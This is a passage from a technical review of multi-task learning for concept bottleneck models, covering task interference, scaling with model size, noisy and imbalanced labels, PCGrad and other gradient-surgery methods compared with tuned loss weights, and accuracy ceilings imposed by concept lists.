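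Relatedness also depends on whether the tasks' inputs vary in similar ways. Wu and colleagues generated artificial tasks whose targets were only about 16 degrees apart. An added task helped when its inputs varied most along the same directions as the main task's, but otherwise it hurt the main task until it had many more examples. Concept labels avoid this problem if they describe the main task's photographs or text. The problem could arise if a developer labels concepts in encyclopedia articles and uses the labeled articles to train a model that mostly reads program code.

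Evidence on whether similarity between languages matters is mixed. Shaham and colleagues combined Spanish with French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. With 118,000 Spanish examples, French tended to help more than the others and Chinese less. With 15.2 million examples, the differences mostly disappeared. In language modelling, similarity seems to matter even with plenty of data. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 billion tokens, half of them Chinese. The other half was nearly all Japanese for one model and nearly all Spanish for the other. The model trained with Japanese predicted Chinese much better, which the researchers attribute to the many words Chinese and Japanese share.

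A language model's main task is to predict the next token, and many concepts that people would choose help with that. A model that recognises legal language can predict "plaintiff" more accurately, so it would probably learn something like that concept without any labels, and adding the labels should do little harm. A concept such as "this paragraph has an even number of words" would use capacity and help prediction almost not at all. Most real concepts are presumably closer to the first kind, but given the vision results, it seems better to measure the effect than to judge it by how related the tasks look.

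### Spare capacity removes both harm and help

Tasks need not interfere with each other if the trunk is wide enough to hold a separate solution for each. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear tasks, each of which needs one unit of width. When the trunk is at least as wide as the number of tasks, there is an optimal solution in which the model for each task is the same as if it had been trained alone. But then nothing transfers between tasks, so training on the others doesn't improve results on a task with few examples. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the trunk narrower than the single-task networks combined.

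They tested this with six text-classification tasks and a network that reads text word by word. The joint network did best with a width of 100, while the best widths for the six single-task networks added up to 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% for joint training and 82.6% for separate training, but joint training lowered accuracy at classifying questions by type from 85.7% to 78.7%. The average may also overstate the benefit of joint training. The largest gain, from 76.4% to 96.0%, was on a set of movie reviews. Another of the six tasks draws on the same reviews, so the joint network may have seen some of the test sentences during training.

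A developer who cares only about the main task has little reason to narrow the trunk for the sake of the average. For concept models, the practical question is how much spare capacity the trunk has, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. When Shaham and colleagues varied the model size and the amount of Spanish data separately, a model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples behaved much like one with 44 million parameters and 3.8 million examples. The other languages began to help instead of hurt at the same point in both. The results depended on the ratio of parameters to sentence pairs, which was about 12 in both models. A large model may therefore have no more spare capacity than a small one if its developers also trained it on proportionally more data.

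### Uneven amounts of data

In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) studied an extremely imbalanced dataset, with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness, and 840 labels for whether an alloy forms a glass-like solid. Few alloys had more than one of these. A network trained on all three tasks predicted resistivity and hardness less accurately than separate networks did. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness.

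Kang then removed resistivity examples and trained the joint network again:

| Resistivity examples | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

The harm depends heavily on the imbalance, since the tasks and the network stayed the same. It is less clear whether a moderate amount of resistivity data helps. The peak of 0.866 is higher than the separate hardness network's 0.832, but Kang got 0.868 in another experiment by training a network on the hardness data alone.

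Kang also reports that joint training improved the glass classifier, which found 72% of the glass-forming alloys, up from 62%. The improvement may come partly from a change in threshold, because the joint classifier was also wrong more often when it predicted a glass, and a measure of how well it ranked the alloys fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.912.

Giving the rare hardness task too much weight hurt both tasks. In the main comparison, Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to make up for the imbalance. With a weight of 10, the joint network scored 0.761 for hardness and 0.874 for resistivity, both better than with a weight of 65. According to Kang, the larger weight made training unstable because the occasional hardness example produced a huge update to the trunk.

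Adding concept labels usually doesn't take training examples away from the main task. Each photograph of a bird, for example, can have both a species label and attribute labels, so the model can learn both from the same image. In a multilingual model with a fixed training budget, however, every French sentence replaces a Spanish one, so part of the measured "interference" is just the effect of training on less Spanish. Multilingual results are therefore likely to overstate how much concept labels would hurt the main task.

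Imbalance can still arise in two ways. First, some concepts are rare, like the eight that Koh and colleagues dropped from their x-ray data. A developer might give rare concepts a very large weight, but Kang's result suggests that this can hurt both the main task and the rare one. Second, the total weight of the concepts can grow with their number. If the developer adds up 5,000 concept losses with a weight of 0.01 each, their combined weight is 50, compared with 1 for the main task. Averaging the losses avoids this, but each concept then gets very little weight.

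### Noisy labels and labels made by machines

The models that developers use to label concepts make mistakes. Wu and colleagues analyse a case in which two linear tasks have the same true target but one has noisy labels. The noise shifts that task's apparent target, which pulls the shared direction away from the true one. Giving the clean task more weight moves it back toward the true one.

The shift shrinks as the amount of data grows. In ordinary linear regression with d independent inputs, n examples and noise of variance σ², the squared length of the shift is about σ² · d / n. With 1,000 inputs and noise as large as the signal, the apparent target is about 17 degrees from the true one with 10,000 examples, and about half a degree with 10 million. Random mistakes in machine-made labels should therefore do little harm to a model trained on a very large amount of text.

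Consistent labelling mistakes don't average out. Suppose a labelling model marks every passage containing the word "court" as legal language, including reports on tennis. More data will only teach the network this wrong concept more accurately. The effect on capability may be small, because "contains the word court" is easy for a language model to represent. But the mistake makes the network harder to interpret, since the concept no longer means what its name suggests.

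When the list of concepts is long, it matters whether they share the same labelling errors. Unrelated errors in each of 5,000 concepts pull the trunk in many different directions, so no direction gets much weight. But if one labelling model makes the same mistake in every concept, for instance by misjudging all text in a certain dialect, the errors add up as the ten aligned concepts did in the example.

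Wu and colleagues also tested noisy labels on a dataset of 112,120 chest x-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They trained networks on pairs of diseases after giving random labels to 20% of the data for one disease in each pair. They scored the networks by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Lowering the weight of tasks that fit poorly with the rest raised the average score by 1.0 percentage point over equal weights. With all 14 diseases and no added noise, the gain was 0.4 points. These gains measure how much reweighting recovered rather than how much the noise lowered the scores, but they suggest the noise had a modest effect.

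### Does interference shrink as models grow?

Most experiments that vary model size find less harm in larger models. In Shaham and colleagues' translation study, when Spanish made up a fifth of the training data, the other languages caused severe interference at 11 and 44 million parameters, none at 176 million, and a clear benefit at 704 million. Royer and colleagues compared joint and separate training in networks of equal size across several image datasets, and joint training generally did relatively better as the networks grew. One of the datasets was CelebA, whose 40 labelled attributes of celebrity faces are much like concept labels.

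More recent work on languages points the same way:

- *Per-language data held constant.* *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered performance in the original four on all five benchmarks, although the amount of data and compute for each language stayed the same. A larger model recovered the loss and had the best score on every benchmark.
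- *Training after the main pretraining.* In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to call software tools in several languages. It improved with up to four or five languages and then got slightly worse. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.
- *English data held constant.* *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding other languages did not hurt performance in English. It attributes the harm in earlier studies to limited capacity and to the quality and distribution of the data, more than to the number of languages.

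Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of width in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*. They trained tiny networks on pairs of yes-or-no tasks and varied the width of the shared layer from 1 to 20. On the hardest pair, the networks got about 76% of the training examples right at width 2, 87% at width 3 and 98% at width 4. From width 7 on, every run fitted all the tasks almost perfectly. The researchers also used a statistical test from quantum physics to check whether a task's answers depended on which task it was paired with. The answers depended on the pairing at width 3, and the effect faded as the layer got wider.

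In the vision experiments of Standley and colleagues, quadrupling the network's parameters made the best task combinations much better but did not make harm much rarer. Adding a partner task caused an average loss of 1.2% in the small network and an average gain of 13.5% in the larger one. Most of that change came from a few very large gains, such as 89% for keypoints when trained with surface normals. The median effect was a gain of about 1.4% in both networks, and partners hurt the main task in 9 of 20 cases in the small network and 8 of 20 in the larger one.

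The answer also depends on the unit of cost. Longpre and colleagues fitted their multilingual runs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the formula

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. They found φ = 0.11, so more languages require more capacity, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own. Quadrupling the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or about 3.8 times the compute. Most of that pays for text in the new languages, which concept labels don't need. The factor of 1.4 for capacity is the more relevant one.

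In this formula, the extra loss from limited capacity shrinks as N grows, but the factor by which a developer must enlarge the model to cancel it, K^(φ/α), doesn't depend on N. A small model and a large one both need 1.4 times the parameters for four times the languages, so the compute multiplier is the same for both. This follows from the form of the equation, so it is more an assumption than a finding, although the formula fits the data well. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a law that also includes the number of experts, which are parts of a network that run only for some tokens. That law could show whether adding experts changes the multiplier.

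*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* cites a 2022 result that, as compute grows, model size and training data should increase at about the same rate. If spare capacity depends on the ratio of parameters to data, as the Spanish experiments suggest, scaling this way adds little of it. But Longpre and colleagues found that adding data also reduced the penalty, though not as much as adding parameters did, so the ratio can't be the whole explanation.

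If concepts took up capacity as languages do, going from one concept to a thousand would require about five times as many parameters. This is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a new language brings its own vocabulary and grammar, while most concepts describe text that the model already has to predict. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed for well-organised multilingual representations grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. But the study also found that trained models get worse as languages are added, so training may not find a good solution even when one exists.

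The correlation of 0.08 between the two vision networks suggests that a developer could not predict the interference in a large model by measuring it in a small one before training the large one. Cao and colleagues got the opposite result for languages. They estimated how much each of six languages contributes to predicting each of the others, in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.989, even with each language's effect on itself excluded. One likely reason is that all languages share the same output format and the same kind of loss, while the vision tasks differ in both. When a language model also predicts concepts, the concepts share a format with each other but not with next-token prediction, so a small model might show which concepts interfere with each other more reliably than how much they harm the main task.

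## Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

If a concept loss hurts the main task, a developer can enlarge the network or give the concepts less weight. A developer can also leave the network size and the weight unchanged and change how training combines the two gradients. These methods assume that tasks harm each other largely because their gradients pull the shared parameters in opposing directions. If that were the main cause of the drop in capability, a better optimizer could reduce the drop without making the model less interpretable.

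### When two gradients conflict

Let g1 be the gradient of the main loss on the trunk's parameters, and g2 the gradient of the concept loss. Their inner product, g1 · g2, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If training takes a small step of size η against some vector u, the main loss falls by about η(g1 · u). A step against the concept gradient therefore lowers the main loss if g1 · g2 is positive and raises it if g1 · g2 is negative. In the second case the gradients conflict. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle φ between them,

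cos φ = (g1 · g2) / (|g1| |g2|),

which has the same sign as the inner product but ignores the gradients' lengths.

Suppose the trunk has only two parameters, with g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−1.2, 1.6). The gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of −1.2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6, an angle of about 127°. Ordinary training adds the two gradients, which gives (−0.2, 1.6). The inner product of this sum with g1 is −0.2, so the step raises the main loss slightly and lowers the concept loss.

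A step that raises the main loss isn't necessarily a mistake. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the sum does fall. The main loss may also recover at the next step. To justify altering the gradients, researchers have to show that conflicts make the finished network worse, not just that they occur.

### How PCGrad alters the update

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each training step it works as follows:

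1. Compute each task's gradient on the shared parameters separately.
2. Take one task's gradient, g_i, and compare it with the other tasks' gradients in random order.
3. Whenever the inner product with another gradient g_j is negative, remove the part of g_i that points against g_j, by replacing g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j.
4. Do the same for every task, always comparing with the other tasks' original gradients. Then add up the altered gradients and pass the total to the usual optimizer.

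Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are, so tasks can still help each other.

In the example, the main gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 · (−1.2, 1.6) = (0.64, 0.48), and the concept gradient becomes (−1.2, 1.6) + 1.2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1.6). They add up to (0.64, 2.08). The table compares this update with some alternatives. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Update | Vector | Fall in main loss (× η) | Fall in concept loss (× η) |
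|---|---|---|---|
| Main gradient only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| Plain sum | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.20 | 2.80 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 2.08) | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Sum with a concept weight of 0.5 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Only the concept gradient altered | (1, 1.6) | 1.00 | 1.36 |

PCGrad lowers both losses, but so does the plain sum with a smaller concept weight. PCGrad also gives the two tasks equal priority, which doesn't suit a developer who only measures how much the concepts hurt the main task. The method in the last row would suit that developer better, because the main loss falls as fast as it would without the concepts.

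### With two tasks, surgery is reweighting

The PCGrad update in the example equals 2.2 g1 + 1.3 g2. Ordinary training with a concept weight of 1.3/2.2, or about 0.59, would move the parameters in exactly the same direction. In general, if two gradients conflict and c stands for −cos φ, the update is

(1 + c · |g2|/|g1|) g1 + (1 + c · |g1|/|g2|) g2.

The shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the gradients have equal lengths, both weights are 1 + c, so the update is the plain sum multiplied by 1 + c. With g2 = (−0.6, 0.8), for instance, the plain sum is (0.4, 0.8) and PCGrad gives (0.64, 1.28), which is 1.6 times as long. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which mostly removes the effect.

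Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove a version of this for any number of tasks. PCGrad amounts to multiplying each task's loss by a weight that changes from step to step. With more than two tasks, the weights are also partly random, because they depend on the random order in which PCGrad compares the tasks' gradients.

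So PCGrad is a direct alternative to scalarization, which means training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. Developers usually train joint bottlenecks this way. For example, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes its training as linear scalarization of the task and concept losses. PCGrad can improve on a well-chosen fixed weight only if changing the weight during training helps.

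### When conflict should do harm

Yu and colleagues expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. The longer gradient dominates the sum. Because of the curvature, a step of ordinary size improves the dominant task less, and damages the other task more, than the gradients predict. Yu and colleagues do not claim that conflict is harmful in itself.

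They measure how similar the lengths are by

Φ = 2 |g1| |g2| / (|g1|² + |g2|²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. They then prove that one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as one ordinary step if cos φ ≤ −Φ, the curvature is high enough, and the step is long enough. In the example, Φ is 0.8 and the cosine only −0.6, so the theorem doesn't apply. If g2 were four times as long as g1 instead of twice, Φ would be 0.47 and the first requirement would hold.

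Yu and colleagues also prove that, for two tasks with convex losses (which have no false minima), PCGrad reaches either the best solution or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops, even if a better solution exists. They consider this unlikely in practice because each training step estimates the gradients from a small random batch of examples.

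The one-unit trunk in the previous section, whose two targets are 60 degrees apart, is an example of conflict caused by limited capacity. Anywhere between the targets, turning the trunk toward one turns it away from the other, so the gradients are exactly opposed. Without noise, PCGrad would stop as soon as the trunk got between the targets, leaving a main-task error anywhere from 0 to 0.75, compared with 0.25 for ordinary training with equal weights. No change to the gradients could bring both errors to zero, because the trunk can represent only one direction.

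### The original results

Yu and colleagues reported gains on several benchmarks:

- *CIFAR-100.* They split this image dataset into 20 classification tasks. A single network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate design, called a routing network, raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- *NYUv2.* This dataset of indoor scenes has three tasks: segmentation, depth and surface normals. Adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task network raised the main segmentation score from 17.67 to 20.17 and gave the best result on eight of nine measures.
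- *Meta-World.* In this benchmark, a simulated robot arm learns to handle objects by trial and error. One network with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

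"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" also tested two partial versions of PCGrad on Meta-World. One changed only the direction of the update and kept its original length, while the other changed only the length. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and changing only the length did much worse. This is evidence against PCGrad merely acting as a higher learning rate. It is compatible with PCGrad acting as a reweighting of the tasks, since changing the weights also changes the update's direction.

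### Tuned weights do about as well

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with the simplest alternative, the unweighted sum of the losses. They gave all methods the same standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a penalty on large parameters. They tested the methods on the 40 face attributes of CelebA, two small vision benchmarks, and the same two sets of robot tasks.

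None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum. On the ten robot tasks, the plain sum did as well as PCGrad once the researchers rescaled the rewards consistently and made some other standard adjustments. They believe the earlier baseline was weak because it lacked this rescaling. On the fifty tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Training time differed much more than the scores. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task, which made training about 35 times slower on CelebA. On the fifty robot tasks, one run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

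They also removed the protections against overfitting on CelebA. Training on the plain sum then quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, which would be unlikely if conflicting gradients were blocking progress. The special methods mainly delayed overfitting, and stopping training on the plain sum earlier worked just as well. This suggests that when gradient surgery helps, it does so partly by making the network fit its training data less closely. Language models that see most of their text only once overfit less, so they would gain less from that effect.

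A plain sum is still only one choice of weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) mapped the whole trade-off in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained 54 small models to translate English into French and Chinese, combining six learning rates with nine shares of French in the training examples, from 10% to 90%. The best of these models form a curve, called the Pareto front, on which a model can improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. A method that reduced interference would produce models beyond this curve.

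PCGrad and the other methods fell on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights. In most runs, the weights they implicitly gave the two languages barely changed during training, which would explain why fixed weights could match them. Replacing Chinese with German gave similar results. With Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples against French's 41 million, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 did best on both languages at once. PCGrad and the other methods ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse on new text.

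The researchers deliberately kept the model small to worsen interference and give the special methods a better chance. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. The researchers then tried using the extra computation for a larger network instead. With ordinary training, a network with four times as many layers ran at a similar speed to the special methods and improved the whole curve.

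Results on CelebA show how easily a gain can come from uneven tuning. Xin and colleagues collected the average errors that different studies reported for the same methods, including the studies that introduced GradDrop and IMTL, two rivals of PCGrad. Some of these errors are below, in percent.

| Study | Scalarization | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| The GradDrop study | 8.71 | 8.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | not reported | 8.69 |
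| The IMTL study | 9.99 | 10.01 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.35 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 8.89 |

Within each row the two methods differ by at most 0.16 points, while the rows differ from each other by more than a point. Kurin and colleagues point out that several studies, including the original PCGrad study, reported results on validation images. Researchers also use those images to choose the best model, so the reported errors tend to be too low. In translation, Xin and colleagues found that a coarse search over learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. Running several seeds therefore isn't enough to show that a new method is better.

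The two critiques differ on loss weights. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on a dataset of street scenes, even though one loss was about ten times larger than the other. On the same dataset, Xin and colleagues got most of their best models by giving the larger loss less than a fifth of the weight. A concept branch seems closer to Xin and colleagues' case, since its losses may differ greatly in size and number, so it would be unwise to leave λ at 1 and attribute the result to gradient conflict.

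### Conflict does not predict harm well

The larger study by Royer and colleagues measured how often gradients conflicted during training. On CelebA, models that performed poorly, such as those early in training, often had many conflicts. But conflicts also became more frequent toward the end of training, while the loss was still falling, and this did not harm the finished models. The share of conflicting gradients depended mainly on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and much less on model size, although model size strongly affects whether joint training hurts performance.

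They also compared PCGrad with tuned weights. To avoid trying every combination, they trained 12 models in parallel, repeatedly replacing the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes of object in six styles such as photographs, paintings and quick sketches, a small network averaged 48.0% accuracy with weights found this way, 46.8% with equal weights and 42.8% with PCGrad. They say such methods were not designed with datasets like DomainNet in mind, where one task spans several styles of image, and this may partly explain PCGrad's low score. On CelebA, with the attributes grouped into eight tasks, a related search reached 91.28%, equal weights 91.23% and PCGrad 91.18%. The choice of method made almost no difference on CelebA, which is the closest of these benchmarks to a list of concepts.

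In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the link between gradient conflict and harm more directly, with one main task and added tasks that matter only if they help it. Starting from the same half-trained network each time, they took a single joint training step and recorded the cosine between the gradients and the change in the main task's validation score. The two were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

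Their explanation is that a conflicting gradient can slow down training on the main task but also limit overfitting. For example, weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, tends to improve results on new data even though its gradient often conflicts with the main task's. The experiment covered only single steps and two main tasks, so it can't rule out harm from a conflict that persists through training. But it does show that the share of conflicting steps is a poor measure of the capability tax.

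Jiang and colleagues also distinguish weak negative transfer, which goes away at some positive weight on the added task, from strong negative transfer, which persists at every positive weight. At equal weights, 23 of 30 pairs of DomainNet styles showed negative transfer. Their method, ForkMerge, trains two copies of the network for a while, one on the main task alone and one on both tasks. It then averages the copies' parameters in the proportion that gives the best validation score on the main task, and repeats the cycle. If the added task only harmed the main task, the method can discard the joint copy.

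Compared with separate training, the average change on DomainNet was −9.62% for equal weights, −9.32% for PCGrad and +2.00% for ForkMerge. For the quick sketches, accuracy was 73.0% with separate training, 50.8% with equal weights and 50.4% with PCGrad. ForkMerge also reached 73.0%, apparently by ignoring the other styles. PCGrad removed almost none of the harm, which suggests conflicting gradients weren't the main cause. Jiang and colleagues attribute the harm to the added images making the training data less like the test data. Concept labels on the main task's own images wouldn't have that effect.

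### Trade-offs that no fixed weights reach

One objection to these findings is that the experiments missed solutions that scalarization cannot find. Xin and colleagues note that if every loss is convex, each point on the Pareto front is the best solution for some set of fixed weights. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that for linear networks, fixed weights generally miss part of the front when the trunk is narrower than the number of tasks. The missing solutions tend to be balanced, with moderately good performance on every task.

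This can happen with three target vectors of length 1, each pair with an inner product of −0.25, and a trunk with one unit. As in the earlier example, a task's error is 1 minus the squared cosine between the trunk's direction and its target. One direction gives all three tasks an error of 0.64, for a total of 1.93, and no other direction improves one task without hurting another. Training with equal weights instead finds directions with a total error of 1.75, each of which leaves at least one task with an error of 0.79 or more. No set of weights gives the balanced direction the lowest weighted error.

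The problem doesn't arise with only two targets and one unit. As the weight on the added task increases from zero, the best direction turns smoothly from one target to the other and passes through every trade-off. It also doesn't arise when the trunk has at least as many units as tasks, because any positive weights then lead to the best solution for every task.

Hu and colleagues also report an experiment on real data in which some of the special methods found balanced solutions that scalarization could not. The strongest reading of the earlier critiques, that scalarization can always match the alternatives, is therefore false. Royer and colleagues accept the theoretical limit but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments.

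For a concept model, the result matters most when the number of concepts exceeds the trunk's width and the developer wants every concept to reach some minimum accuracy. With fixed weights, a few concepts might then fall below that minimum, which would make the model less interpretable but not necessarily worse at the main task. A developer who cares mostly about the main task wants an unbalanced solution anyway, which is easier to reach with fixed weights.

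### Gradient surgery in language-model training

Most of the critical experiments used small networks, and Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Here, the reward was based on correctness for mathematics and on another model's rating for general chat.

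The gradients from the two kinds of data often conflicted, but not equally in every part of the network. If PCGrad tests for conflict once across the whole model, it can therefore alter the gradients of modules that had no conflict. Modular Gradient Surgery applies the PCGrad steps separately within each module, such as an attention or feed-forward layer. The table gives average benchmark scores, including tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

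| Model and measure | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all tests | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama, mathematics | 34.1 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama, chat | 23.4 | 28.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen, all tests | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 58.9 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, chat | 38.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

Modular surgery raised the overall average by 4.3 and 4.5 points over plain mixing, but by only 0.1 and 0.7 points over ordinary PCGrad. The modular version helped more when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third kind of training data for Llama. The averages were then 27.3 for plain mixing, 30.3 for whole-model surgery and 32.6 for modular surgery.

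These gains are larger than most in the vision studies, and the models are closer to those that a developer of an interpretable language model would use. It is unclear whether tuned weights would have done as well. The experiments covered only three mixtures of mathematics and chat, with 10%, 50% and 90% mathematics, and only on Qwen. Even the 90% mixture scored lower on mathematics than training on mathematics alone, so changing the proportions did not remove all the interference. But this doesn't show that surgery would beat the best mixture. The two kinds of data also produced gradients of different lengths, so surgery would have shifted weight toward the shorter one, and a different fixed weight might have provided part of that benefit.

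Unlike a single λ, the modular version gives each module its own pair of loss weights, so the concept loss could count for less in an attention layer where the two losses conflict and keep its full weight elsewhere. It is unknown whether this benefit justifies the added complexity in concept training. Cai and colleagues report negligible overhead with their training software.

Researchers still disagree about gradient surgery. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) repeats the warning that methods designed to resolve gradient conflicts, including PCGrad, can reduce performance. *AutoScale* (2025) takes a middle position and uses measures of gradient conflict and length to help choose fixed loss weights. If measurements taken early in training can identify a good λ, developers could get some of the benefit of surgery without performing it at every step.

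### Do concept and task losses conflict?

No published work appears to measure gradient conflict between the concept loss and the task loss in a concept bottleneck model. One of the closest papers, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), trains a bottleneck with extra losses that tie each concept to the right region of the image. It compares gradient lengths to set the weights of these extra losses once, early in training. This corrects for differences in gradient length but doesn't test whether the gradients conflict in direction.

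The closest measured case comes from radiology. In *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that write a report on a medical image while extra heads, essentially a concept branch, predict clinical labels from the same visual features. They found a "negative ratio" of 53.8% between the gradients for report writing and those for the clinical labels. They call this substantial and say it confirms an intrinsic conflict.

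If the ratio is the share of comparisons with a negative cosine, it is weak evidence of conflict, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. 53.8% is only slightly higher, and it doesn't show how strong the conflicts were or whether they made the reports worse.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an optimizer that looks for a direction that improves every task, then lengthens the step. Across eight existing systems, it raised measures of clinical accuracy by an average of 2.3% on one dataset and 1.9% on another. For one system, precision on clinical findings rose from 0.382 to 0.424, and a measure of overlap with the radiologists' wording rose from 0.329 to 0.349. The fixed weights and learning rates in those systems therefore left some room for improvement, though part of the gain could come from the longer steps, which act like a higher learning rate.

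The bird and knee experiments by Koh and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In both, adding the concept side task lowered the main task's error, so it did no net harm for an optimizer to remove, even if the gradients conflicted at many steps.

Even "weak" negative transfer can reduce capability if the concepts also have to be accurate. A developer might avoid all harm to the main task at λ = 0.01 but need λ = 1 to make the concepts reliable. Methods that protect only the main task don't solve this problem. ForkMerge, for example, would choose its averages by species accuracy, so it could discard most of what the network had learned about wing colour.

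### What a better optimizer could remove

Better optimization can recover the capability lost to poor training, such as a badly chosen λ, a concept gradient so large that it overwhelms the main task's gradient, or steps that overshoot where the loss curves sharply. For a concept branch, this could be most of the lost capability, provided the trunk has enough capacity for both tasks. The evidence favours tuning λ and the learning rate first, then trying gradient surgery if a performance gap remains.

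Gradient surgery also slows training. A developer can keep the number of separate gradients at two by treating a whole concept list as one task, but in the translation experiments, two gradients still made training about 2.4 times slower. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of −0.06 used earlier, using that extra time for ordinary training would lower the loss by about 5%, so surgery would have to lower it by more than that to be worthwhile. The overhead may be much smaller with better software, as it was for Cai and colleagues.

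A more drastic approach is to stop some gradients from reaching parts of the network, as the language model Steerling-8B does. If the concept loss can't change the trunk, it can't interfere there. But the concept head then has to use whatever features the main task produced, as the linear probes did in the bird experiments, where they were much less accurate than the bottlenecks.

None of these methods can restore information that a bottleneck discards. Suppose two sparrow species are equally common and have the same values for all 112 attributes. A species head that receives only those values must make the same prediction for both species, so it can't identify more than half of the birds correctly. Its average cross-entropy loss on these birds is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bird. These limits hold for every setting of the head's parameters, so changing the optimizer can't remove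 them.

In a real bottleneck, training can get below that limit if the concept values are continuous. The trunk might give one sparrow a score of 0.91 for "brown wing" and the other 0.94, and the head could learn to tell them apart by the difference. This is leakage, and training might reach it sooner with a more effective optimizer. Accuracy would improve, but a person who read "brown wing" in both cases would not know why the network had named different species.

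## What a concept list leaves out

Any concept list limits how accurate the network can be, and the two sparrow species with identical attributes are one example. A developer who has some data with true concept labels can estimate this limit before training the network.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let c stand for the concept values of an input and y for its correct label. The head gives the same answer for every input with the same c, so it does best by choosing the most common label among them. It is then right with a probability equal to the largest P(y | c). Averaging over all combinations of concept values gives

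best accuracy = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c).

Suppose a set of photographs is divided equally among four bird species, one crow, one cardinal and two sparrows. The crow and the cardinal each have a unique combination of concept values, but the two sparrows share one. The ceiling on accuracy is then ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%. The formula has no term for the network, so this limit is the same at any network size.

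If one sparrow made up 40% of the photographs and the other 10%, the ceiling would be 90%. But the head would reach it by labeling every sparrow as the common species, so it would never identify the rare one.

The bottleneck's loss has a matching floor, the conditional entropy H(y | c), which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. With four equally common species, it is ½ · ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. Once an ordinary network's loss falls below that floor, no amount of training compute can bring the bottleneck to the same loss, so its compute multiplier is infinite.

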